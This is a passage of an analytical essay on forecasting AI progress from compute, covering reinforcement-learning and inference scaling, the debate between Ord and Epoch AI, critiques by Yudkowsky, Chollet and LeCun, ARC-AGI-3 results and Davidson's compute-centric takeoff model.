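In reinforcement learning, a model trains on text it generates itself, rather than on existing text as in pre-training. The developer sets a problem with a checkable answer, such as solving a mathematics question or writing a program that must pass certain tests. The model makes several attempts, each with a long chain of reasoning, and a checker marks the results. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely, and the process repeats.

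In reinforcement learning, a model uses about 2 FLOP per parameter to generate each token and about 6 more to learn from it. If a model with 100 billion parameters makes 16 attempts at each of a million problems, using 10,000 tokens per attempt, it generates 1.6 × 10¹¹ tokens and uses about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 1/80 of a pre-training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. But the model learns little from this computation, because the only feedback on a 10,000-token attempt may be "right" or "wrong". Toby Ord of the University of Oxford estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that reinforcement learning gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as next-token prediction.

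A trained model can use extra compute in two ways, which *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) calls sequential and parallel. It can write a longer chain of reasoning, or it can make many separate attempts and pick one, for instance by majority vote. In a transformer, each new token in a chain takes slightly more compute than the last, because the network has to relate it to everything already written. The idea of using more compute at run time is much older than language models. Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Kasparov, did most of its computing during play, when it evaluated over 100 million positions a second.

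The rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, applied to the pre-training text, leaves out the compute used for reinforcement learning and inference. An estimate based on chips and training time includes reinforcement learning if the reported time covers it, but still leaves out inference.

### Trading training for thinking

*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) estimates how far one kind of compute can replace the other. As MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* summarises the result, a developer can save about one order of magnitude of training compute by using one to two orders of magnitude more inference compute. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* states the trade-off in reverse, with ten times the inference compute often helping as much as 3 to 10 times the pre-training compute.

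MIRI gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. To score 70%, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP need 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP need 111,300. The smaller models therefore write about 14 times as much. (MIRI calls this 1.4 orders of magnitude, but its token counts give 1.2.)

The difference in compute is smaller, because a smaller model uses less compute per token. If developers trained both models at 20 tokens per parameter, the models would have about 91 billion and 289 billion parameters. At 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, the smaller model would use 2.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to reach the score, 4.5 times as much as the larger model's 6.4 × 10¹⁶. Training the smaller model saves 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough for its extra inference compute on about 40 million jobs of that size. A laboratory that wants to demonstrate a capability once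 would therefore use less compute with the smaller model, but a company that expects to sell the capability to a huge number of customers may do better with the larger one.

### Why GPT-5 was probably a smaller run than GPT-4.5

OpenAI had used about 100 times more training compute for each whole-numbered generation of GPT than for the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5's pre-training would have taken 10²⁷ FLOP if it had followed that pattern. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier the same year. GPT-5 was nevertheless better at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

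Epoch AI explains that developers typically used to spend only about 1% as much on post-training as on pre-training. The new reasoning techniques let developers match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. For example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and still $2 million on post-training. Epoch AI calls the tenfold figure rough because it rests on limited data and varies by benchmark.

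This explains why OpenAI could use less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI ran short of time. Post-training at that size would have needed many more experiments, each slower and more expensive, and more high-quality training problems than OpenAI had. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI was alarmed that GPT-4.5 seemed worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models.

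Some people took GPT-5 as a sign that scaling had stopped working. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow tested this with Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and came out within eight months. tmychow extrapolated from their scores and found that GPT-4.5, with ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, did about as well as the trend predicted, or slightly better. Mertens and colleagues had found GPT-4.5 inefficient for its size, but the two analyses disagree mostly about how big the model was. Mertens and colleagues put its compute at 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, far more than ten times GPT-4's.

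### Is it compute, or training compute?

People who say that compute still drives progress may mean that spending more of it, on anything, makes models better, which the evidence supports fairly well. They may also mean that you can tell how capable a model is from its training compute, and the evidence counts heavily against that.

GPT-5 is one of many counterexamples to the second claim. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. If they had kept up with the fivefold yearly growth of the largest runs, they would have used about 56 times as much as GPT-4 by the end of that period. A chart of capability against training compute would show most of these models bunched together on the compute axis, even though the later ones could do far more.

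The same finished model can also perform very differently depending on how much compute it uses at inference. OpenAI's charts for o1 show its score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rising from about 20% to 80% as inference compute grew 100-fold. By Forethought's exchange rate, that increase is equivalent to using 10 to 100 times as much pre-training compute, or one to three years of growth at the fivefold rate. Ranking models by training compute alone misses this difference. Legislators' compute thresholds have the same problem because, as GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* describes, they are based on training compute.

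A defender of effective compute could count reasoning as another gain in algorithmic efficiency, as P2 allows. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* does this and finds a compute-equivalent gain of about ten on three science and mathematics benchmarks. Counting reasoning this way preserves the comparison between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, but the multiplier then depends on the task and on how many tokens the user pays for, as well as on the training method. Lu points out that researchers haven't agreed on a formula for scaling after pre-training.

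GPT-5 fits the broader claim about compute well. OpenAI's spending on research compute, which includes experiments as well as final training runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5 did. In the o1 charts, scores rose steadily with each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning or inference compute. OpenAI also needed new methods and suitable training problems, so these results don't show that compute was the only cause. They suggest that forecasters should track several kinds of compute separately, and that each could reach its limits at a different time.

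### How far reinforcement learning can scale

Ord thinks reinforcement learning is close to its limit. In the o1 charts, 100 times more inference compute raised the AIME score from 20% to 80%, but 100 times more reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Reinforcement learning therefore needs about twice as many orders of magnitude of compute for the same improvement, so matching a 100-fold increase in inference compute would take about a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

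A later chart for o3, o1's successor, fits this well, with the score rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. Ord also finds that o3, which had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, matched o1 with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 needed about a third of o3's tokens, but this is weaker evidence because Ord has to assume that GPT-5 had another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning.

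He then converts this into an equivalent amount of pre-training. If 1,000 times more inference is worth 100 times more training, as earlier studies suggest, then the jump from one GPT generation to the next would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. This inefficiency hardly mattered while reinforcement learning used very little compute. If it uses 1% as much as pre-training, increasing it tenfold raises total compute by only about 9%. But a chart from xAI suggests that Grok 4 used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, so another tenfold increase would multiply the total by 5.5.

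Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord is reading slopes from a handful of points on one company's charts. It also points out that the slope depends on the algorithm. In one study of reinforcement-learning scaling laws, a method called Scaled RL had more than twice the slope of GRPO, another reinforcement-learning algorithm, on comparable benchmarks. Doubling the slope in Ord's argument would make reinforcement learning as efficient as inference and shrink his millionfold increase to a thousandfold. However, the study used far less compute than o1 or o3, and nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the improvement holds at larger scale.

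Epoch AI's figures are hard to reconcile with Ord's. Its article on GPT-5 says that tripling post-training compute had become at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute, whereas Ord's rates imply it would be only as useful as a 1.4-fold increase in pre-training compute. Some of the gap may come from whether one credits post-training with the longer answers it makes possible. I would not put much weight on either number until developers publish more training curves.

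### Who pays for the longer answers?

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord argues that longer answers account for most of the benefit of reasoning. He compares Anthropic's reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet with an earlier model that he assumes was its starting point. He attributes the improvement he measures at the same number of tokens to reinforcement learning, and the rest to letting the model write more.

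| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (percentage points) | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had used the same data to suggest a roughly even split. They compared the earlier model with the reasoning model after switching off its hidden reasoning, but the reasoning model still wrote answers about twice as long. Ord's method corrects for that difference, but it covers only one pair of models. It would also miss any benefit of reinforcement learning that appears only in long answers, and the extra tokens might have been useless without that training.

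The split matters because a developer pays for training once but for inference every time the model is used, so having more customers doesn't spread the inference cost. On MATH level 5, the longest answers used up to 30 times as many tokens. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord raises the same problem for METR's time horizons, which leave out the cost of each attempt. A system that can do a week's work isn't much use to an employer if it costs more than a person's weekly wage, and a company hoping to run thousands of automated researchers would also have to pay for each one's inference.

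Epoch AI argues that new capabilities can be expensive at first but become cheaper over time. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold over those eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that costs generally fall 5- to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI system first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that.

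*The Price of Progress* (2025) supports this with a large collection of benchmark prices. For frontier models, the price of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Lu cites an even faster fall from the *AI Index*, in which the price of matching GPT-3.5 on the MMLU exam questions fell more than 280-fold in two years. These price falls reflect cheaper chips and stiffer competition between sellers as well as better algorithms, so a forecaster who adds them to a separate estimate of hardware progress will count some of the gain twice.

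The price of old capabilities can fall while the price of new ones rises. *The Price of Progress* itself says that much recent progress has required more costly models. Whether cheap models catch up with expensive ones also depends on the measure. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove that cheap models eventually close the gap on any score with a ceiling, because the leaders run out of room to improve. On a measure without a ceiling, such as the length of task a model can complete, the leaders can stay ahead indefinitely. An engineer who wants reliable help with hour-long tasks will soon be happy with a cheap model, while one who wants to delegate ever longer projects will keep paying for the best. Epoch AI adds that distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use, so benchmark-based estimates may overstate how fast prices are falling.

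I think Epoch AI's reply counts against the claim that the burden is permanent, but doesn't rebut Ord's point about the frontier. If a person would do the $50,000 task for $5,000, the AI system would become competitive after one year if its cost fell tenfold a year, or after about 17 months if it fell fivefold a year. That delay is modest for a forecast of economic effects, but the falling cost of an existing capability doesn't help a developer afford the next one.

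### A slowdown from 2027?

In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord expected at most a bit of slowing in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He thought developers could increase reinforcement learning compute about tenfold before it matched pre-training compute, and roughly tenfold again after that. By his exchange rates, that 100-fold increase is equivalent to multiplying pre-training compute by about 4.6, or roughly one year of growth at the old pace of fivefold a year. He guessed that scaling would contribute about half as much to AI progress as it had since 2020, though he allowed that developers might find a new way of using compute.

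Epoch AI agreed that the recent growth in post-training couldn't last. It cites an estimate that post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months, and in September 2025 it thought such growth could continue for little more than a year. But it expected developers to return to larger training runs afterwards, and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 in September 2026, but leading developers now disclose so little about training that outsiders can't easily check the prediction.

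Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) warns that demand for inference from AI agents, which work through very long texts, may soon exceed what the available chips can supply. This could raise the price of frontier models, while most users move to cheaper ones. But Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. If that continues, developers can lengthen their models' reasoning faster than they can buy chips.

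Ord's forecast will be hard to test on benchmarks alone. He points out that METR's time horizons could keep lengthening because developers spend more on each attempt, and that reinforcement learning mostly improves skills a computer can check, which are also the easiest to benchmark.

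## The objection from insight and architecture

Ord and Epoch AI disagree about how far developers can push reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, but both assume that developers will keep building AI in roughly the same way. Other critics expect a new idea to change how AI systems use computation, and they doubt that anyone can use a trend in compute to predict when such an idea will arrive. Some think it will bring powerful AI sooner than the trend implies. Others think today's methods will never produce powerful AI, however much compute developers use.

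### Yudkowsky's case

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for an earlier AGI date in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a mostly imaginary conversation with Moravec, later forecasters and a character who speaks for Open Philanthropy. He wrote that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. He expected AGI to become possible when the computing power required, which falls as knowledge grows, meets the rising amount available.

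Cotra's model has the same two lines, and its requirement also falls over time. Yudkowsky objects that only the rising line comes from good data. Nobody has charted what researchers know or how much computation each advance saves, and a careful estimate of the brain's computing power doesn't show either.

Yudkowsky's best-known argument is an analogy with energy use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know that neurons and chips use energy in completely different ways. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because we know so little about how brains compute.

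One difference he considers already visible is that a typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to do a huge number of things at once. A fast chip can do them one after another with the same number of operations, but a slow parallel machine can't always imitate a fast serial one. He is therefore confident that a good enough design would need fewer operations per second than a brain.

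Karnofsky replied that he would take a forecast in watts seriously if AI systems got steadily better as they used more power, if their power use were only now approaching the brain's, and if there were no better measure. He thinks computation meets conditions like these, and the scaling laws support him on the first. His argument is a good reason to prefer FLOP to watts, but it doesn't show that an AI system will need about as many FLOP as a brain, a lifetime or evolution.

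### Did the earlier forecasts fail?

Yudkowsky also argues from history, in which he sees the same mistake made three times. In his telling, Moravec predicted in 1988 that strong AI would arrive around 2010, when supercomputers would match the brain's 10¹³ operations per second. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but no such AI appeared. Someone later estimated that evolution had used about 10⁴³ operations, and then Open Philanthropy chose a third biological quantity.

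In comments on the essay, readers who had checked Moravec's book disputed the first case. Moravec had expected 10¹³ operations per second in a $10 million supercomputer before 2010, but in a $1,000 personal computer only by 2030. He also wrote of human equivalence in 40 years, which would be 2028. On that reading, it is too early to say that his forecast failed.

Yudkowsky then cites Platt's law, a half-serious rule that every forecast puts strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's median of 2050, published in 2020, fits it exactly. Matthew Barnett compared the law with a collection of past forecasts, and their trend line didn't match it well. According to Astral Codex Ten, the match improved when he left out every predicted date after 2100, which gave a median of 25 years. Barnett admitted that this cutoff was arbitrary. Even if forecasters do tend to say "a few decades", that wouldn't make any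 particular forecast wrong.

Yudkowsky's joke about efficiency growth has held up better than the law. When his Open Philanthropy character mentions that compute requirements halve every two to three years, Yudkowsky replies that he had been wondering which adjustable number made the answer come out at thirty years. The joke has held up because efficiency growth was the input Cotra got most wrong.

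### Could old methods have caught up?

The most serious part of the objection is that researchers will reach AGI by a different route, which a model can't represent by speeding up progress along the present one. Yudkowsky tested the compute-centric view against past systems. If better algorithms only halve the compute needed every two to three years, the methods of 2017, without transformers, should have matched GPT-2 with about twice its compute, and the methods of 2006 should have played professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times as much compute as AlphaGo. He found both implications hard to believe.

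Later measurements support Yudkowsky on transformers. Even in Gundlach and colleagues' small experiments, LSTMs needed several times as much compute as transformers, and the gap grew with scale. As his example from 2006, Yudkowsky points to the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films. The winning entry of 2007 averaged the predictions of 107 models. A modern engineer would expect to train one bigger model instead. At the time, though, wider neural networks helped little and deeper ones didn't work, so researchers had no standard way to turn a larger budget into a better result.

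Cotra replied in the comments that her requirement for a given year is the compute that a large team of good researchers would buy if they had as much money as they needed and a few years, perhaps two to five, to solve the task. This definition doesn't assume that the software already exists. Under it, she thought a team could have reached GPT-level performance a couple of years earlier with somewhat more compute, and AlphaGo's level several years earlier with significantly more, though she was unsure of the ratios.

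This answers the charge of absurdity, because the requirement already includes some new ideas. But it makes the requirement much harder to check, because an experimenter who trains a 2020 network design on today's chips still can't find out what a well-funded team in 2020 would have discovered if it had spent years looking for something better.

### What has happened since 2021

Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective concludes that no shift has yet been large enough to invalidate the measure. Scott Alexander counts only two sharp changes in the trends. Training runs began to grow faster around 2010, which Cotra already knew. Around 2024, reasoning models began to use much more compute while answering, and the length of task they could complete started to rise faster. He thinks this second change was too small to upset a forecast that spans about twelve orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's estimate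 that reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain is consistent with his view. At the recent rate of growth in effective compute, a gain of that size takes about a year.

Two of Yudkowsky's examples also fit the framing better than he expected. He used mixture-of-experts to illustrate how a modest new technique could upset Cotra's calculation, although he doubted that it would prove useful. Developers later adopted it, and researchers now describe its benefit as a multiplier on compute. He also suspected that GPT-style models would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he expected of GPT-4. But GPT-4.5, which used ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, performed roughly as well as the trend predicted. The best systems since then have also had reasoning training, so nobody knows how much further pre-training alone would have improved models.

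Alexander's verdict depends on what the measure includes. Byrnes lists training on human feedback, reasoning, tools and the ability to handle images among the changes that "are not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'". No amount of extra pre-training would have let GPT-2 process a photograph. The trend in effective compute continued through these changes but didn't predict them.

### An argument for an earlier date

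Yudkowsky thought Cotra's date was too late. He reasoned that researchers rarely lose knowledge and look for methods that need fewer resources, so the resources required by the best available method should keep falling in ways outsiders can't foresee.

He also put the argument in terms of biological anchors for readers who insist on them. Someone who understood nothing about minds might have to rerun evolution to build one, while someone who understood them perfectly might need little more than the computation of one brain. He estimated that gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment used to train neural networks) had already cut the computation required to ten orders of magnitude below evolution's, and he expected further ideas to reduce it more.

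Yudkowsky's Open Philanthropy character objects that if Cotra's brute-force route would work, her date is a rough upper limit, so the anchors are informative. If it wouldn't work, the missing idea could take longer than her forecast allows, and there is no reason to call the forecast too late. Yudkowsky conceded that there was "some justice to that". He separated his claim that the anchors are very little evidence about the date from his own view, which doesn't depend on them, that AGI will come sooner than Cotra forecasts. He offers no measurement of how fast knowledge grows, so that view rests mostly on his judgement.

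In 2022, Astral Codex Ten pointed out that a new paradigm could also need more compute. Deep learning needs far more than Moravec allowed for, because he left out training. Yudkowsky himself held that forecasters like Moravec had expected AI too soon, so it is odd to use their failures to argue that a forecast is too late.

By 2026, Alexander no longer thought a date in the 2050s was plausible. He reads Yudkowsky as saying that AGI could come sooner either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because somebody found a better method before it did. So far the evidence favours the first. Astral Codex Ten reports that when John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's later model, the estimated date of AGI moved to 2030 without any new paradigm. If AGI arrives around then, Yudkowsky will have been right that Cotra's date was too late, but her error will have been in a growth rate,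 which anyone using her method could correct.

### The case for a later date

Many critics argue that scaling up current methods can't produce human-level intelligence. Karnofsky replied to the general form of this argument in 2021. He argued that the forecast would be too early only if AI needed breakthroughs that researchers couldn't achieve over several decades, even with the money and talent that any obvious weakness would attract. He also complained that people who say AI lacks "true understanding" hadn't defined it well enough to predict which tasks would be hard for AI.

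That complaint doesn't apply to François Chollet, who created the Keras software library. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he distinguishes skill at a task from the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. With enough training data or built-in knowledge, a developer can get a system to almost any level of skill at a task. A chess program that has played millions of games may beat every human without being able to learn draughts. Chollet therefore defines intelligence by how much a system can learn to do from a given amount of experience and prior knowledge, across tasks it hasn't prepared for.

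This directly challenges P1. Test scores that rise with compute could show that developers are giving models more skills without improving their ability to learn. If transformative AI has to handle problems that nobody foresaw, a curve of those scores against compute would measure the wrong quantity.

Chollet also published a test, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need very little outside knowledge, so that a system can't do well just by training on more text.

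Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has a different reason for doubt. He thinks a system has to learn how the physical world behaves, from data such as video, and use that knowledge to plan. In September 2026 he still called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. If he is right, P4 has no answer for language models, because no finite amount of effective compute would be enough.

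### Six months of ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs Chollet's tests, released a much harder one, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It puts the player into small, unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all the environments. The foundation's published results, in *ARC-AGI-3*, *Claude Opus 5* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (all 2026), show how quickly AI systems improved.

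| Date | Model | Test set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Best frontier score at release | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Verified result | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

Astra's two scores come from the same day but from different harnesses, the software that connects the model to the game. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the foundation uses its score for comparisons. The Provider Adapter harness also uses features that OpenAI designed to manage what stays in the model's context during a long game.

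People who expect current methods to keep working can cite these results as strong evidence. ARC-AGI-3 targeted the weakness that Chollet had identified, and scores for models from the established companies rose from almost zero in March to well over 50% by September. Those scores refuted the claim that language models couldn't learn an unfamiliar game.

But the results don't show that training compute was responsible. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the largest runs would only slightly more than double in six months. Better training methods, more practice on similar problems and longer reasoning are more likely explanations for most of the rise, and outsiders can't separate their effects because companies disclose so little. The 37-point difference between Astra's two scores came from the harness alone, with no additional training.

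Chollet's side can point to Claude Opus 5, which scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 but 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3. Near-perfect skill at the first kind of puzzle didn't give it a similar ability to learn the second. Chollet's definition of intelligence also divides performance by experience, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much relevant practice Astra had. People can solve these games without having read a large part of the internet or trained on millions of exercises. The foundation says it isn't claiming Astra is AGI.

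This defence makes Chollet's distinction less useful for forecasting. If a high score on unfamiliar games never counts as evidence of learning, because the training might have contained something similar, then forecasters can no longer use the distinction to predict what AI systems will fail to do, though they can still use it to predict how much data and practice the systems will need. LeCun can more easily set the results aside, since the games are much simpler than the physical world, but the results show that his objection to language models doesn't extend to all learning by action.

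### Do new ideas need compute?

If insight limits progress, a forecaster might do better to count researchers than chips. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, surveyed more than 400 AI researchers for *"The Main Resource is the Human"* (2023). The respondents more often saw a shortage of talented people than a shortage of compute as the constraint on their work. The answers are now more than three years old, and most AI researchers don't train frontier models, so the survey is better evidence about the field at that time than about the few companies that do.

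Those companies use a lot of compute to look for ideas, as OpenAI's spending on experiments shows.

Carl Shulman, a researcher with links to Open Philanthropy, argued in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay that compute has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the human labour going into AI has grown by only a few. More compute lets researchers run more experiments and adopt methods that would have been useless on smaller machines. He concluded that much of what looks like progress in software follows from progress in hardware, and that forecasters should give compute the most attention.

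Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, replied that this doesn't justify ignoring labour. A fixed number of researchers still add to knowledge every year, so steady labour can produce steadily better algorithms. Shulman agreed that when compute and labour rise together, you can't tell from the trends alone which contributes more. He relied on experiments that vary software and hardware separately.

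The correction to Kaplan and colleagues' scaling advice is a good example of an idea that needed compute. Byrnes suggests that it took until 2022 partly because the mistake hardly mattered until training runs became very large, and partly because finding it required many expensive runs. The transformer is a counterexample, since its inventors needed only a small budget to come up with the idea and show that it worked on translation. But the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with scale, so they couldn't tell from that experiment how valuable it would become.

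Compute therefore seems to matter less for having ideas than for testing which are worth using at the frontier. This makes effective compute more useful for forecasting while budgets grow, because larger budgets help produce the insights that sustain the trend. If compute growth slows, the supply of insights could slow too. This dependence on compute may not hold for a method that works well at small scale, which researchers could develop without large experiments.

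### When would an insight break the measure?

In chess, whether a compute multiplier can describe progress in algorithms depends on the playing strength chosen as the target. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, used tests of old and new chess programs to compare progress in software and hardware. As Astral Codex Ten quotes him, modern algorithms would have let a team win the 1995 world computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's compute, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a factor of 1,000. For matching a 1995 program, twenty years of ideas were therefore equivalent to about 50 times more compute. But Christiano says the old algorithms basically can't reach the playing strength of 2015 by scaling up, so no multiplier describes the gain at that level.

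Mark Xu, another alignment researcher, proposed a way to keep compute as a measure of progress. In his model, each method improves with more compute over a certain range, beyond which returns drop steeply. New methods mainly extend that range, so progress at the frontier can still depend mostly on compute, while new ideas keep the extra compute useful. Kosoy found it suspicious that one smooth relation between compute and performance would hold across very different algorithms. Xu's model also requires each new method to arrive before the old one reaches the end of its range, and a trend in compute can't guarantee that.

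An experiment could test whether a particular innovation is equivalent to a single multiplier on compute. Researchers would train the old method with increasing amounts of compute and see whether it eventually matched the new one on several unrelated tasks. If it did, and needed a similar multiple of compute each time, effective compute would capture the innovation's benefit. If the old method levelled off before matching the new one, or needed ten times the compute on one task and a million times on another, no single multiplier would describe the benefit.

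A compute-based forecast would still be useful after a thousandfold gain in efficiency, which would move the predicted date by only about three years at recent growth rates. It stops being useful if a new method needs less compute than developers already have. Grok 4's training run already used about 500 times the unadjusted lifetime anchor of 10²⁴ FLOP. If someone found a way to make AI learn as efficiently as a person, the date of AGI would depend on when they found it, and further growth in compute would hardly matter. Byrnes expects the eventual successor to language models to need very little compute.

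An early sign would be a system trained from scratch with about 10²² FLOP that matched Astra's 62.7% on the Standard harness. That is a 50,000th of the compute used for Grok 4. At Ho's estimated tenfold gain in efficiency per year, a reduction that large would take almost five years, so seeing it within one year would be strong evidence of a break from that trend. The system would have to learn without a larger model's outputs and also do well on unrelated tasks, because a program designed only for these games could need little compute without being a step towards AGI.

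## Takeoff models built on effective compute

Efficiency could also depart from its trend if AI systems took over the search for better algorithms. Cotra's model leaves this out, because its algorithms improve at a steady rate however capable AI becomes. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), a report for Open Philanthropy, includes it. The report estimates the length of takeoff, which it defines as the time between AI that could do 20% of the world's cognitive work and AI that could do all of it. The model's median estimate is about three years.

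### Distance and speed

Davidson keeps P1 and P2 and treats takeoff as a distance to cover at a certain speed. The distance is the ratio of the effective compute needed to train AI that can do 100% of cognitive tasks to the amount needed for 20% of them. He weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. AI counts as able to do a task if a company could profitably hand it over after a year or less of adjusting its software and working practices. To automate the task, companies must also have enough compute to run copies of the AI in place of everyone who does it. World output is about $100 trillion a year, and about half of that pays for human labour, so automating 20% of cognitive tasks would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year.

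Davidson's best guess is that, with 2020 methods, it would take 10³⁶ FLOP to train AI that can do all tasks and 10³² FLOP for the first 20% of them, a gap of four orders of magnitude. The larger figure builds on Cotra's anchors, and the gap is his own judgement. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size might be enough to go from 20% of tasks to all of them, which suggests a gap of about five orders of magnitude. He gets a smaller estimate from human brains. People with 10% larger brains score about 5 IQ points higher on average, so a tenfold larger brain would, on a very bold extrapolation, add about 120 points. Davidson takes this to imply a gap of one or two orders of magnitude. He considers anything from one to eight plausible.

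The brain comparison is weak because it puts intelligence on a single scale. Davidson points out in a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, that people may have automated over 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people farmed, using methods that are far from able to automate the rest. If AI automates its first 20% of tasks in a similar way, the gap could be much wider than the brain data suggest.

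For speed, he splits effective compute into three factors:

effective compute of the largest run = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

He assumes that investors "wake up" once AI can automate about 6% of tasks. From then on, the share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run triples each year until it hits a cap, while world spending on chips doubles every three years. With human investment alone, effective compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year at first and 0.4 once the share of chips stops rising. Crossing the gap then takes about eight years, or twelve in a more detailed simulation.

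AI speeds up research by doing some of it. If AI automates a fraction x of research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x). AI may also produce far more than people did on the automated tasks, but the tasks left to people limit total output. Davidson's best guess about the strength of this bottleneck caps the multiplier at 1/(1 − x)³. Automating half the tasks would therefore multiply output by between two and eight.

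This affects all three factors. Automated software research improves algorithms, automated chip design increases FLOP per dollar, and automated work in the wider economy raises world output, some of which pays for more chips. Each of these allows a larger training run, which then automates more tasks. The full *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that AI starts to contribute more than growing human investment when it has automated about 25% of tasks in software and hardware research. For spending on chips, the figure is about 45%. These thresholds come from a simple version of the model without the bottleneck. The threshold for spending is higher mainly because machines and equipment, which AI can't replace in the model, do half the work in the wider economy but only 30% in hardware research and none in software research.

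With this feedback included, the best-guess takeoff falls from twelve years to five. Davidson then ran 10,000 simulations, drawing inputs from ranges he considered plausible. The median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, and 80% lasted between 0.8 and 12.5 years. The median is shorter than five years partly because the typical gap in these simulations is only 3.3 orders of magnitude. The simulations also allow for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work.

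### One simulated run

With Davidson's best-guess settings, AI can do all cognitive tasks in 2044. Astral Codex Ten describes a very similar median scenario, in which the largest training run uses about 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022 and effective compute then grows mostly because companies spend more. Investors recognize AI's potential around 2034. About five years later, in the best-guess scenario, effective compute reaches 10³² FLOP and AI can automate 20% of tasks.

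By that stage, Davidson expects AI to have automated 20 to 40% of the cognitive tasks in AI research, making research 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. Effective compute then has to grow another 10,000-fold, which takes about five years, with the fastest growth at the end.

The table gives median doubling times, in years, across all his simulations.

| Years before AI can do all tasks | Software efficiency | FLOP per dollar | World output |
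|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 21.1 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

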